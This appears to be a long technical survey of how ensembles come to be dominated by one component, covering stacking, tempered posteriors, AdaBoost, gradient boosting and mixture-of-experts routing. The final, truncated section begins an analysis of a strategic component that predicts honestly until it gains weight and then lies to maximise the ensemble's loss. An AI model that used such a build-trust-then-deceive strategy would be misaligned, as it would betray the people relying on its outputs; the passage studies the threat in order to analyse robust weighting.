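In small samples, stacking can concentrate weight on one model faster than Bayes' rule does. If six of the first ten tosses are heads, the observed frequency is 0.6, so stacking gives the 0.6 model all the weight, while its posterior probability is only 69%. Stacking gives one of the two coin models a weight of 1 in about three quarters of ten-toss samples. Yao and colleagues report the same kind of instability, and found that their estimates of the left-out probabilities were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter.

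Computing those probabilities exactly requires refitting every model once per observation, so they are approximated instead. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) points out that a weighted average of the candidate models cannot reproduce every process. For example, even the best blend is too spread out to match the normal distribution with mean 3.4.

### Tempered posteriors

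Another approach keeps the update but lowers the learning rate. A tempered posterior multiplies each weight by p^η with η below 1, so each toss moves the log odds by η × 0.405. The table compares the weight of the 0.6 model under the three methods after 1,000 tosses.

| Heads | Bayesian posterior | Tempered posterior, η = 0.1 | Stacking weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 502 | 83.5% | 54.0% | 51% |
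| 506 | 99.2% | 61.9% | 53% |
| 516 | over 99.99% | 78.5% | 58% |
| 530 | over 99.99% | 91.9% | 65% |

Tempering with a constant η only delays the point at which the posterior settles on one hypothesis. At η = 0.1, the log odds after 100,000 tosses are typically as large as untempered log odds after 1,000. Tempering also never changes which of two models with equal priors has more posterior weight. And it loosens the bound on the mixture's extra loss to log(1/w)/η, which is ten times larger at η = 0.1.

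*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) proposed tempering for a different failure, in which the posterior does not settle on the nearest hypothesis. In one experiment, about half the data points lay exactly at the origin and the rest were scattered around the line y = 0. The hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree up to 50, each with the same noise level at every x. The flat line was nearest in KL divergence and had plenty of prior weight. In experiments of this kind, the posterior still moved to more and more complicated models as data accumulated, and these predicted badly as measured by squared error.

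The problem arose because the blend had a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. No single hypothesis allowed the noise to vary from place to place, but a blend of curves can imitate this because its forecasts spread out where the curves disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen say standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. For squared error, they recommend SafeBayes, which picks η by going through the data in order. It scores each hypothesis separately and weights the scores by the posterior, so a blend's advantage over its members doesn't count. On 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and avoided the problem.

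McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, that once the posterior concentrates around a single best hypothesis, all values of the tempering parameter η in a fixed positive range give almost the same forecasts. Choosing η well can still help in small samples, but in large ones it cannot fix forecasts that are wrong because the model is wrong. The result does not cover the tied coin models, since neither is best, but the pair at 0.42 and 0.6 illustrates it. With any fixed η, the weight ends up on 0.42, although a blend with 5/9 of the weight on that model would be exactly right.

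In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated regressions that omitted a relevant variable and used several methods to choose η from the data. The values from SafeBayes settled near a constant, while those from cross-validation of the Bayesian forecasts fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. They also prove that, for standard models with continuous parameters, the posterior still closes in on a single parameter value if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n. Shrinking η as fast as 1/n can prevent this, but then extra data no longer make the posterior more certain, even when the model is correct.

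### Scoring the blend inside the posterior

The weights given by Bayes' rule are also those that minimise the weighted average of the hypotheses' log losses plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The average is lowest when all the weight is on the hypothesis with the smallest loss, and the penalty matters less as data accumulate, so the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis. Tempering changes only the size of the penalty.

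*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average of the losses with the loss of the average forecast. The weights then converge to the best blend. If a single hypothesis is true, that blend puts all its weight on it, and the new posterior concentrates much as the ordinary one does. Otherwise, the weights can stay spread out however much data arrives. In one example, similar to the coin problem, a regression model with a fixed coefficient is fitted to data generated with a coefficient of 2 or −2 at random. The standard method used for comparison, a generalised form of Bayes' rule, estimates a single coefficient, whereas the new method can recover the mixture of two.

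This gives up the convenience of Bayes' rule, because a designer cannot update the weights from the previous weights and the latest observation alone, and has no explicit formula for the posterior even in simple models. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, October 2026) removed part of this difficulty with an approximation that standard sampling software can handle. The approximation uses several copies of the model, each with its own parameters, and gives every copy the same fixed weight in the forecast. For log loss, the result is a tempered Bayesian posterior over equal blends, which combines Minka's change of hypotheses with Grünwald's change of learning rate.

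With two copies of the coin model, each set to either 0.4 or 0.6, the possible blends are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Without the tempering, the blend at 0.5 beats the better of the other two by about 15 nats on average over 1,000 tosses. More copies allow finer blends, and the approximation error is inversely proportional to the number of copies, but each copy adds a full set of parameters to sample.

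## Boosting: how one learner can outvote the rest

Boosting builds an ensemble by training simple classifiers, called weak learners, one after another. Each new learner trains on data that gives more weight to the examples earlier learners got wrong, and the ensemble then combines their predictions in a weighted vote. Accurate learners get much larger votes than mediocre ones, so a single accurate learner can outvote many others.

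### How AdaBoost sets the votes

Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost in the same 1997 paper as Hedge. The algorithm starts with labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, and gives them equal weights that sum to 1. In each round it fits a learner to the weighted examples, then adds up the weights of the examples the learner gets wrong. This sum is the learner's error, ε. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, writes the learner's vote as

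α = ½ × ln((1 − ε) / ε).

AdaBoost then multiplies each example's weight by e^α if the learner got it wrong and by e^(−α) if the learner got it right. It rescales the weights to sum to 1 and begins the next round.

| Error | Vote | Learners with 40% error that it outvotes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.203 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.099 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2.298 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 3.453 | 17 |
| 0 | infinite | any number |

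In AdaBoost, a learner with 1% error outvotes eleven learners with 40% error even if all eleven agree, but twelve that agree would outvote it. AdaBoost's votes are half the log-odds weights that Nitzan and Paroush found to be best for independent components, and halving every vote doesn't change the result. But boosted learners are not independent, and AdaBoost measures each one's error on differently weighted examples.

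Hedge and AdaBoost both use multiplicative updates, but Hedge lowers the weight of a component that makes mistakes, while AdaBoost raises the weight of an example that a learner gets wrong. AdaBoost doesn't change a learner's vote after assigning it. If the strongest learner in a spam filter relies on a phrase that spammers later stop using, the learner keeps its full vote until someone retrains the filter.

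### A learner with no training errors

The formula gives a learner with zero error an infinite vote. The reweighting step fails too, because it multiplies every example's weight by zero.

scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.ensemble._weight_boosting*, part of a widely used Python library, gives such a learner a vote of exactly 1 and stops adding learners. If the perfect learner comes first, it is the whole ensemble. If it comes later, its vote may be too small. The library leaves out the factor of ½, so an earlier learner with 10% error has a vote of 2.197 and wins whenever the two disagree. In a two-class problem, any earlier learner with an error below about 27% has a larger vote than the perfect one.

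The library also applies a learning rate to the ordinary votes but not to the perfect learner's. At a rate of 0.1, the vote of a learner with 10% error falls to 0.22, and the perfect learner outvotes four such learners. A designer could avoid this inconsistency by adding a small constant to both ε and 1 − ε in the formula. With a constant of 0.001, a perfect learner's vote would be 3.45, about the same as for an error of 0.1%.

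*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) assumes that no learner is perfect, since otherwise "there would be no need for boosting". That is reasonable in the paper's setting, where the training examples cover every possible input. In most applications the examples don't cover every input, and a deep enough decision tree can memorise them without learning much that applies to new ones. By default, scikit-learn uses trees that split the data only once, which rarely fit it perfectly.

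### How reweighting limits an early learner

Suppose there are ten examples and the first learner gets one wrong. Its error is 0.1, so e^α is 3. The wrong example's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and each of the other weights falls to 0.033. After rescaling, the wrong example holds half the total weight. The first learner's error under the new weights is exactly 0.5, so a copy of it would get a vote of zero. The same happens after every round, whatever the learner's error, so the next learner can get a nonzero vote only by doing better on the examples the last one got wrong.

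Reweighting the examples after each round can prevent any one learner from taking over. Suppose there are three examples and three learners, each wrong on a different example. The first learner has a weighted error of 1/3 and gets a vote of 0.347. The second has a weighted error of 1/4 and a vote of 0.549, and the third has a weighted error of 1/6 and a vote of 0.805. Any two learners together outvote the remaining one, so the ensemble gets all three examples right, while each learner alone gets only two. The last learner's vote is more than twice the first's, even though all three are equally accurate on the original data.

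If the rounds continue, the three learners take turns and each one's share of the total vote approaches a third. *Overview of AdaBoost* (2023) discusses this kind of cycling, which Rudin and colleagues proved for some cases in 2004. According to the overview, Belanich and Ortiz proved the general conjecture in 2023.

More generally, an early leader loses control if later learners keep beating chance by a fixed amount. Suppose the first learner gets ten of 1,000 examples wrong and each later learner has an error of 0.4 under the weights it faces. Twelve later learners together have more voting weight than the first. Freund and Schapire also proved that the ensemble's training error is at most the product of 2√(ε(1 − ε)) over all rounds, where ε is the weighted error of each round's learner. This factor is 0.199 for the first learner and 0.98 for each of the others, so the bound falls below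 1/1,000 after 260 rounds beyond the first. The ensemble then makes no training errors, so the later learners outvote the first on all ten of its mistakes.

The reweighting has much less effect when the remaining examples are too hard for the available learners. If each later learner has an error of 0.49, its vote is only 0.02, and it takes 115 of them to outweigh the first. scikit-learn trains at most 50 learners by default, so the first would keep its majority. If a new learner does no better than chance, the library discards it and stops training.

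### Mislabelled examples

AdaBoost cannot distinguish a hard example from a mislabelled one. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the first learner has found the true rule, its error is 0.1, and the mislabelled examples hold half the total weight in the next round. On the reweighted data, the true rule is no more accurate than random guessing, while a learner flexible enough to reproduce the wrong labels can receive a large vote. The reweighting therefore reduces the influence of the first learner, even though its rule is correct.

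In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2010) prove how bad this can get. They treat boosting as minimising a potential, a loss that depends on each example's margin. The margin is the total vote for the correct label minus the total vote against it. AdaBoost's potential is e^(−margin), so a margin of −3 gives a loss of about 20, while a margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the potentials of two later algorithms, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, among those the theorem covers. All three potentials are convex, which here means that the loss on a wrong answer keeps rising at least in proportion to the ensemble's confidence in it.

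The proof uses two learners whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and four examples whose true labels are all positive. The table gives the values in this construction for AdaBoost's potential when each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. The votes that minimise the potential are 1.32 for the first learner and 1.41 for the second.

| Examples | First learner's output | Second learner's output | Weighted total |
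|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 | 1.32 |
| Two identical | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.006 |
| One | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

The first learner alone gets every example right. But a large vote for it brings a heavy penalty on the flipped copies of the first example, so the algorithm limits that vote. The last example raises the second learner's vote until it is slightly larger than the first's, and the ensemble gets the two identical examples wrong. Long and Servedio prove that, for every convex potential satisfying mild conditions and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, some set of examples like this leads to 50% error on the true labels.

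The votes in this example are nearly equal, but Long and Servedio show that the same failure can happen with one learner in complete control. They rotate the examples so that one learner is enough to minimize the potential. The algorithm gives that learner the whole vote in the first round, and later rounds change nothing because the potential is already at its minimum. The learner is wrong on half the examples, and stopping early cannot help.

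Limiting the sum of the votes does not solve the problem either. In another of their constructions, there are two kinds of example, and each learner is right on one kind and wrong, but half as strongly, on the other. Equal votes would classify everything correctly. But if one kind is slightly more common and the learners' outputs are small enough, the algorithm gives one learner the whole vote and gets nearly half the examples wrong. With outputs this small, the potential is almost a straight line, so raising the margin of an example that is already right reduces the potential about as much as correcting a wrong one. The result is the same with clean labels, so the failure here is due more to the limit than to the noise.

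Long and Servedio also ran experiments with 21 learners that give yes-or-no answers. They designed the data to favour a bloc of eleven learners, but on half of the examples only five of the eleven are right. An equal vote among all 21 would have classified all 4,000 examples in each dataset correctly before they flipped any labels. After they flipped 10% of the labels and ran 100 rounds of boosting, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

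These cases are constructed, and ordinary noisy data may be less damaging. Still, *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) describes AdaBoost's sensitivity to random label noise as well documented. Its experiments support Freund's BrownBoost algorithm, which Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover because its potential is non-convex.

Mansour and colleagues argue that the convex potential does not cause the failure. Their own algorithm also minimises one, but it can restrict a learner's vote to part of the input space, as in a decision tree. On Long and Servedio's data, this version learns the best possible predictor at any noise level. When the algorithm gives each learner one vote that counts everywhere, it fails as before. Long and Servedio had also pointed to noise-tolerant boosting methods that sort examples into separate groups during training. Both results suggest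 that a learner does less damage when its vote counts only where it has been useful. Mansour and colleagues do not analyse how well their method predicts on unseen inputs.

### Gradient boosting and the first trees

Practitioners now mostly use gradient boosting for tabular data, in implementations such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost (Fang, Tan and Hooker, 2025, *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression*). The method adds up the outputs of many decision trees. When predicting a number, each new tree fits the residuals, the differences between the true values and the ensemble's current predictions. There is no separate vote, so a tree's influence depends on the size of its outputs.

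If the values to predict average 100 and the ensemble starts from zero, the first tree accounts for the whole 100 and the others only adjust it. In *DART*, Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015) measured this on a task of locating CT scan images along the length of the body. They compared the absolute value of each tree's average output over the training data, and the 100th tree's was about 15 orders of magnitude smaller than the first's.

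That number exaggerates the difference. With squared error, the first tree leaves residuals that average zero, so every later tree's average output is also zero, apart from rounding errors. A later tree could add 5 to half the predictions and subtract 5 from the rest, and its average output would still be zero. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach therefore also averaged the absolute values of the outputs, and the first tree's average was still orders of magnitude larger than the others'.

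The standard remedy is shrinkage, which multiplies each new tree's output by a constant such as 0.1, usually called the learning rate. In the example with an average of 100, the first tree then contributes 10, the second 9 and the third 8.1. The first seven trees supply about half of the 100, and the first 22 supply about 90%. The 100th tree contributes about 34,000 times less than the first, which fits the gap of roughly 4 orders of magnitude that Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach measured with shrinkage. Shrinkage spreads the first tree's influence over the first few dozen trees, but trees added much later still contribute little to the average.

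### Dropping trees during training

Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach's method, DART, temporarily removes a random set of trees before fitting each new one. The new tree fits the residuals of the trees that remain, so it partly reproduces the output of those removed. If DART removed k trees, it multiplies their outputs by k/(k + 1) when it puts them back, and the new tree's by 1/(k + 1). For example, if it removes only a first tree that contributes 100, the new tree also learns to contribute about 100, and DART scales each to about 50. If a later round removes one of these trees, its 50 is split again with that round's new tree.

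On the CT task, the average contribution of DART's trees hardly fell from the first to the last. With 1,000 trees, the prediction error was 27.98 for DART, 29.28 for gradient boosting with shrinkage and 32.33 for a random forest, which trains its trees independently. DART also had the lowest error at every smaller ensemble size. The benefit was much less clear on a face-detection task, where DART's best accuracy was 97.14% and ordinary gradient boosting's was 97.07%. Gradient boosting was more accurate than DART at three of the five ensemble sizes.

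Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach suggest that having trees contribute evenly could also help when the quantity being predicted changes over time. An operator could periodically replace some trees with ones trained on new data, without losing a tree that supplies most of the prediction.

Fang and colleagues combine dropping trees with a method by Zhou and Hooker that averages the trees instead of adding them up, so every tree has the same weight. Averaging alone recovers at most half of the pattern in the data. Once the average predicts half of the true value, each new tree fits the other half, and the average stays at half. Dropping trees reduces this problem because the method calculates the residuals from only some of the trees but divides their sum by the full number of trees. With a learning rate close to 1 and 90% of the trees dropped, each new tree fits about 91% of the true value, and a final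 rescaling makes up the rest. Fang and colleagues were surprised to find that dropping more trees improved overall performance. When the method drops every tree, it becomes a form of random forest.

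## Mixture-of-experts routing: why a few experts attract most of the work

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks a few small subnetworks, called experts, to process each input. Training improves the experts that the router already picks, so a few experts can end up with most of the inputs while the others stop learning, a state called routing collapse. Designers of large language models work hard to prevent it. But the number of inputs an expert processes is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

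### How a layer picks its experts

In a language model, the layer receives a vector of numbers, x, for each token. The router compares x with a learned vector for each expert, which gives every expert a score. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become positive weights that sum to one. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest weights, and the layer's output is

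y = Σ g(i) × Eᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, g(i) is the weight of expert i and Eᵢ(x) is its output.

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.58, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08. If k is 2, the layer runs only the first two experts. Some models use the weights 0.58 and 0.21 as they are, and others rescale them to 0.73 and 0.27.

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues, in which every expert ran on every input. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues introduced top-k routing for very large networks. It lets designers add experts without adding much computation per token. Cohere's 2026 model Command A+, for example, has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion for any one token.

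### The feedback loop

A router starts with random scores, so some experts get more tokens than others before the network has learned anything. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how these favoured experts then receive more of the training signal and improve sooner, and how the router learns to score them higher and sends them still more inputs.

Hua, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Input Domain Aware MoE*, derive this loop from the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change each parameter. In their analysis, training moves the router's vector for expert i in proportion to

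Σ g(t, i) × (s(t, i) − s̄(t)) × x(t),

where the sum runs over the tokens t that the router sent to expert i. The term s(t, i) measures how much the loss on token t would fall if the layer's output contained a little more of expert i's, and s̄(t) is the weighted average of this number over the chosen experts. An expert therefore attracts tokens like those on which it did better than the other chosen experts. The change is larger where the expert already had a large weight, and an expert that the router didn't choose gets no change at all. Hua and colleagues conclude that imbalance is built into this kind of training.

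A large weight has less effect than their account suggests. When the router picks two experts and their weights sum to one, the formula for the first reduces to g(1) × g(2) × (s(1) − s(2)) × x. The product of the weights is largest when they are equal and approaches zero as one expert's weight approaches one. So a lead grows mainly because the busier expert improves and neglected experts learn nothing. In layers that apply softmax to all the experts before choosing, an unchosen expert's score still changes, but it falls whenever the chosen experts are reducing the loss.

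A router computes new weights for every token, whereas Hedge and Bayes' rule keep a running weight for each component. An expert can therefore have a weight of 0.9 on a word of Arabic and zero on a line of code. Its overall share of the work, usually called its load, is an average over many inputs.

The components also change as the router uses them. Under Hedge, a better component eventually overtakes one that leads by luck, but in a mixture-of-experts layer the lucky expert gets more training, which gives it a real advantage. It may then be the best expert in hindsight only because it was trained more, so comparing the layer with its best expert would not reveal the problem.

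### A two-expert model of collapse

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduces the loop to two experts with one score each. At every step, the router picks an expert at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores divided by a temperature T. It then updates each score r:

r ← r + η × (a × c − γ × r + b).

Here c is 1 for the expert that the router picked and 0 for the other, so a is the strength of the feedback. The forgetting rate γ pulls scores back towards zero, b is a constant push that an expert might get because the data suit it, and η is a small step size. When η is small enough for the randomness to average out, the gap y between the two scores changes at the rate

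a × tanh(y / 2T) − γ × y + h,

where h is the difference between the experts' b values, called the bias below. The term tanh(y / 2T) is the difference between the experts' shares of the tokens.

Without a bias, equal load is always an equilibrium. Near it, tanh(y / 2T) is about y / 2T, so feedback widens a small gap at a rate of a / 2T while forgetting closes it at a rate of γ. Equal load is therefore unstable when a exceeds 2γT. The next table gives values for γ = T = 1, where this threshold is 2.

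| Feedback strength a | Leader's share with no bias | Opposing bias that dislodges the leader | Share the same bias would give the rival without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 69% | 0.01 | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.42 | 60% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.07 | 74% |

As the feedback strengthens past the threshold, the leader's share rises steeply but without a jump. It changes abruptly when the bias shifts far enough. Suppose a is 4, expert A has 98% of the tokens, and the data slowly start to favour expert B. A's share falls only to 85% as the bias approaches 1.07, and then drops below 1%. Removing the bias doesn't restore A's lead, because B then holds 98% of the tokens. A regains the lead only if the bias reaches 1.07 in A's favour. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Kiselev also simulated the original rule with batches of tokens and found that, as a increased, the gap between the two switching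 points grew roughly as the formula predicts.

Kiselev shows that equal load across N experts becomes unstable when the feedback strength a reaches NγT, which is 128 for 128 experts with the same γ and T. The same equations also have a second stable state, in which one expert dominates, from a feedback strength of about 7.8. At that strength, the dominant expert takes about 85% of the tokens, and at a strength of 10 it takes 99%. Between about 7.8 and 128, equal load can therefore survive small disturbances but collapse after a large one.

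The model leaves out much of what happens in a real layer. A chosen expert gets the same bonus whether it did well or badly, and experts never learn. All inputs are alike, so the experts cannot divide the work between them. Kiselev notes that the model also omits top-k selection, router noise and interactions among more than two experts. To look for similar behavior in trained networks, he built small ones with two experts, including a classifier of handwritten digits. Without balancing, a stronger bias made the load more uneven and reduced accuracy. The experts had to be very small for accuracy to suffer noticeably, because a larger one could classify all ten digits alone. These networks sent each input to only one expert, and an expert that had lost all its inputs was even harder to revive than the equations predict.

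Hua and colleagues' account includes the performance signal that Kiselev's omits. An expert that is good at Arabic attracts Arabic tokens and can lose others, so the same loop can produce a useful division of labour as well as a collapse. But their derivation has no forgetting term and gives no threshold below which equal load is stable. The remedy implied by Kiselev's model is to weaken the feedback, for example with a higher temperature, whereas Hua and colleagues remove it by using a statistical model to group inputs into clusters, assigning the clusters to experts, and training this router separately from the task. Their router did better than existing routing methods in their tests on questions about images.

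### Balancing the load

The most common remedy adds a second loss to the one the network is trained to reduce. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, give it as

λ × n × Σ f(i) × P(i),

where n is the number of experts, f(i) is the fraction of a batch's tokens that the router sent to expert i, P(i) is the average router weight of expert i over the batch, and λ sets the strength. Suppose there are four experts and the router picks one per token. Leaving out λ, the loss is 1 if the load is equal, 2.08 if both the fractions and the average weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 4 if one expert gets everything. Training cannot adjust f(i) directly, because it is a count. It adjusts P(i) instead, and pushes down hardest on the experts with the most tokens.

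Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization*, explain that strongly balancing the load across experts can slow learning or limit the final quality. They also warn that a layer can look balanced and still waste capacity. For example, some designs split experts into groups and use a fixed number from each, but groups that train on similar tokens may learn the same things.

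Loss-free balancing avoids the extra loss. It adds a bias b(i) to each expert's score before top-k selection and updates it after every batch:

b(i) ← b(i) + u × sign(average token count − token count of expert i).

After each batch, an overloaded expert's bias falls by u and an underloaded expert's rises by u. If u is 0.01, closing a one-point gap between the two takes 50 batches. Both balancing methods keep a neglected component in use, as the minimum weight does in fixed share, but they do it by redirecting tokens.

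Teng and colleagues point out that an expert can receive its fair share of tokens and still handle them badly. Their method keeps the auxiliary loss and gives extra weight in training to the experts with the highest losses. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, it averaged 67.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the auxiliary loss alone and 64.3% for loss-free balancing. When they forced tokens to middle-ranked experts, the resulting increase in loss was 4.3% smaller with their method.

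The gap between the two standard methods may not be general. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, found that the number of texts over which a method balances the load matters much more than the choice of method. They trained 98 small model configurations on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, which made it easy to see whether an expert specialised. Because a single training text is usually in one language, balancing within it forces the router to spread that language over all the experts. Balancing over 64 texts lets each expert keep to one language while the total load stays even, and all four methods they compared worked well with that many texts. In models with 9.6 billion parameters, experts were equally well used whether the loss covered 4, 16 or 64 texts, but the models predicted text better when it covered more texts.

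### Is some imbalance healthy?

If experts specialise, a designer should expect uneven load on a particular kind of text. Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* after running OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems. The model has 32 experts per layer, so each would process about 3% of the tokens under equal load. The expert in position 11 reached 20% in at least one of the 24 layers. They consider mild imbalance a natural property of a well-trained model and prefer to move work between processors instead of changing the routing. But their measurement is a maximum over layers on one kind of text, so it does not show whether an expert specialises in mathematics or is busy on all kinds of text.

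To tell these apart, one can check whether the busiest experts change with the subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports that they mostly do not. In each of three models, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sets of busy experts for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.87, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The paper calls these recurring experts a "standing committee". It also reports very uneven routing, with Gini coefficients of 0.90 to 0.95, on a scale that runs from 0 for equal shares towards 1 for complete concentration. These coefficients are hard to interpret because choosing 8 of 64 experts already gives at least 0.875 for any single token.

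*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports a different result for one of the same models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The leading experts for different languages had an overlap of 0.60, but those for languages and for tasks such as mathematics had an overlap of only 0.19. The result evidently depends on how a study selects the leading experts and which kinds of text it compares. Routing was much more even in Command A+, which the paper examines in more detail, and the busiest half of the experts handled about 62% of the work.

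They then tested whether groups of experts in Command A+ specialise. For each of three languages and three skills, they picked the 16 experts that the router favoured most relative to other text, and blocked the router from using them. Removing the Arabic group raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats per token, above their threshold of 0.64, which they based on removing 16 random experts. No other language's loss rose by more than 0.43. Only the Arabic group passed all their tests. Removing the Spanish group damaged both Spanish and Arabic, and the results for mathematics depended on how they measured the damage.

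An expert may also specialise in several unrelated kinds of text, which a single subject label wouldn't capture. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert, then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had only one subject, its 20 features would fall into one cluster, whereas 20 random features would fall into about 17. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues suggest that balancing over small batches encourages experts to handle unrelated kinds of text, for the same reason that Falke and colleagues found narrow balancing harmful.

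Some specialisation is therefore real, but uneven load is weak evidence for it. An expert can receive a large share of the tokens because it processes that kind of text well, because it does something that all text requires, or because the router favoured it early in training.

### Load and influence

Many methods for shrinking mixture-of-experts models remove the least-used experts, on the assumption that busier experts matter more. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE. They ranked experts by four statistics, including how often the router picks an expert and how much weight it gives the expert on average. At each of 200 tokens, they ranked the active experts by one statistic and measured how the loss changed when they removed the highest-ranked expert, and separately when they removed the lowest-ranked.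 If the statistic tracked importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have done more damage. They repeated this for every statistic at five layers of each model, and none of the 60 combinations showed a reliable effect.

Redundancy seems to explain this. In layers 0 to 9 of OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, so it hardly mattered which ones were removed. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431. That was also the only layer where the router's weight for the token itself predicted an expert's importance, and the effect was small. Busy experts are also replaceable in Command A+. When Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts most widely shared across kinds of text, accuracy on 80 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell by only about 11 percentage points, with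 no sudden drop.

Individual experts can still matter for particular predictions. In an example from *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model completes the sentence "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Disabling one expert in one layer cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

A few experts have far more influence than this. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched several models for experts that produce extremely large output values in the early layers. They skipped these "super experts" whenever the router selected them and compared the results with those from skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts. The table gives average benchmark scores. The first two rows use harder reasoning tests than the other three.

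| Model | Super experts removed | Original score | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary mode | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |

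On mathematics problems, the damaged Qwen3 model repeated itself until it reached the length limit in almost every answer. Su and colleagues trace the damage to the first token of the text. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores on that token, and their huge outputs turn it into an attention sink, a token that receives much of the attention from later tokens regardless of its meaning. Removing the super experts from Qwen3 cut attention to the first token by about 90%.

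This explains how an expert can have a small load and a large influence. In a text of 2,000 tokens, the first token is 0.05% of the work, but every later token depends on it. Pruning the least-used experts can therefore remove an essential one. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) lists super experts that this rule would remove.

It also explains why Engmann and colleagues found no such experts. They removed one expert at one token and measured the loss at the same token, so their results would not include an effect that reaches later tokens through attention.

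These experiments measure how much a model depends on an expert, which is different from control as defined at the start. The super experts' outputs are much the same for every text, and removing these experts makes the model incoherent. Removal cannot show whether changing their outputs could steer the model towards a chosen answer.

### Collapse and adversarial training

Pavlitska and colleagues studied collapse in image classifiers, where they could compare each expert with the whole network. They replaced parts of ResNet, a standard network, with mixture-of-experts layers and trained the resulting networks to sort images into 100 classes. For some networks, they used adversarial training, which includes images altered slightly to cause mistakes. They balanced the load with either the switch loss, a version of the auxiliary loss above, or an entropy loss, which rewards an even spread of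 average weights across experts.

The switch loss did not prevent collapse with either kind of training. An ordinarily trained network with eight experts sent nearly all the test images to one expert, which was as accurate alone as the full network. The entropy loss kept several experts in use, and no single expert was as accurate as the full network.

The researchers then took networks that used adversarial training and the switch loss, bypassed the router, and sent every image to one fixed expert. They tested five versions with different numbers of experts. In three of them, some experts did better alone on altered images than the full network did. These experts classified about 25% of the altered images correctly in the versions with 4 and 16 experts and about 22% in the one with 32, up to 7.5 percentage points better than the original ResNet. On unaltered images, the router's choices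 were usually better than any fixed expert.

Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that collapse made these experts robust by concentrating the adversarial training on them, but they did not test that explanation separately. The full networks that best resisted altered images used the entropy loss and two experts per image, so the result does not make collapse a good design goal. It does show that a router under attack can select the wrong experts even when the network contains better ones.

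## A component that is accurate at first and lies later

A strategic component can predict accurately until it has a large weight and then start to lie. The harm depends mainly on whether all rounds matter equally. If they do, multiplicative weights reduce the component's influence about as fast as they increased it, so it gains little by waiting. If one round matters far more than the others, the component can keep its influence until that round and lie then.

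### One honest component and one malicious one

Etesami and colleagues study the smallest ensemble in which this can happen, with two components that answer yes-or-no questions. The honest component is right with probability μ in every round, regardless of earlier rounds. The malicious component has access to μ and the right answer, and gives either that answer or the wrong one to make the ensemble's total loss as large as possible.

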